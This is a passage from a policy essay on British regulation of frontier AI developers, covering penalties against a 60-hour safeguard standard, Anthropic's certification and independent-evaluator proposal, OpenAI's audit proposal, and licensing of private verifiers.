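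Companies should be penalised for failing the 60-hour standard or making false statements, but not whenever they miss a target they set for themselves. If the stricter company's safeguards had lasted 90 hours, it would have missed its own target but met the British standard. It should have to explain this publicly, but a fine would encourage it to promise only 60 hours next time.

Anthropic's proposal would have developers certify each year that they had followed their own safety frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation. On its own, certification would reward companies for having frameworks that were easy to follow. Anthropic therefore adds an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. To stop companies from choosing the most generous evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly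 rated ones at random. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish their concerns.

OpenAI also wants yearly audits, based on common standards that would let several countries use the same audit. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already draws on international and American risk management standards and on the frontier safety laws of several jurisdictions. Britain could ask for a short supplement on British requirements, which would take less work than a new document and be easier to compare with what the company tells other regulators.

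*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the July bill in Congress, supports licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests do not yet exist. Under that bill, the government would still set the standard, and the verifiers would work out how to check it. Where no good test exists, a British regulator would have to rely more on the company's own evidence, and it should say so when it publishes its decision.
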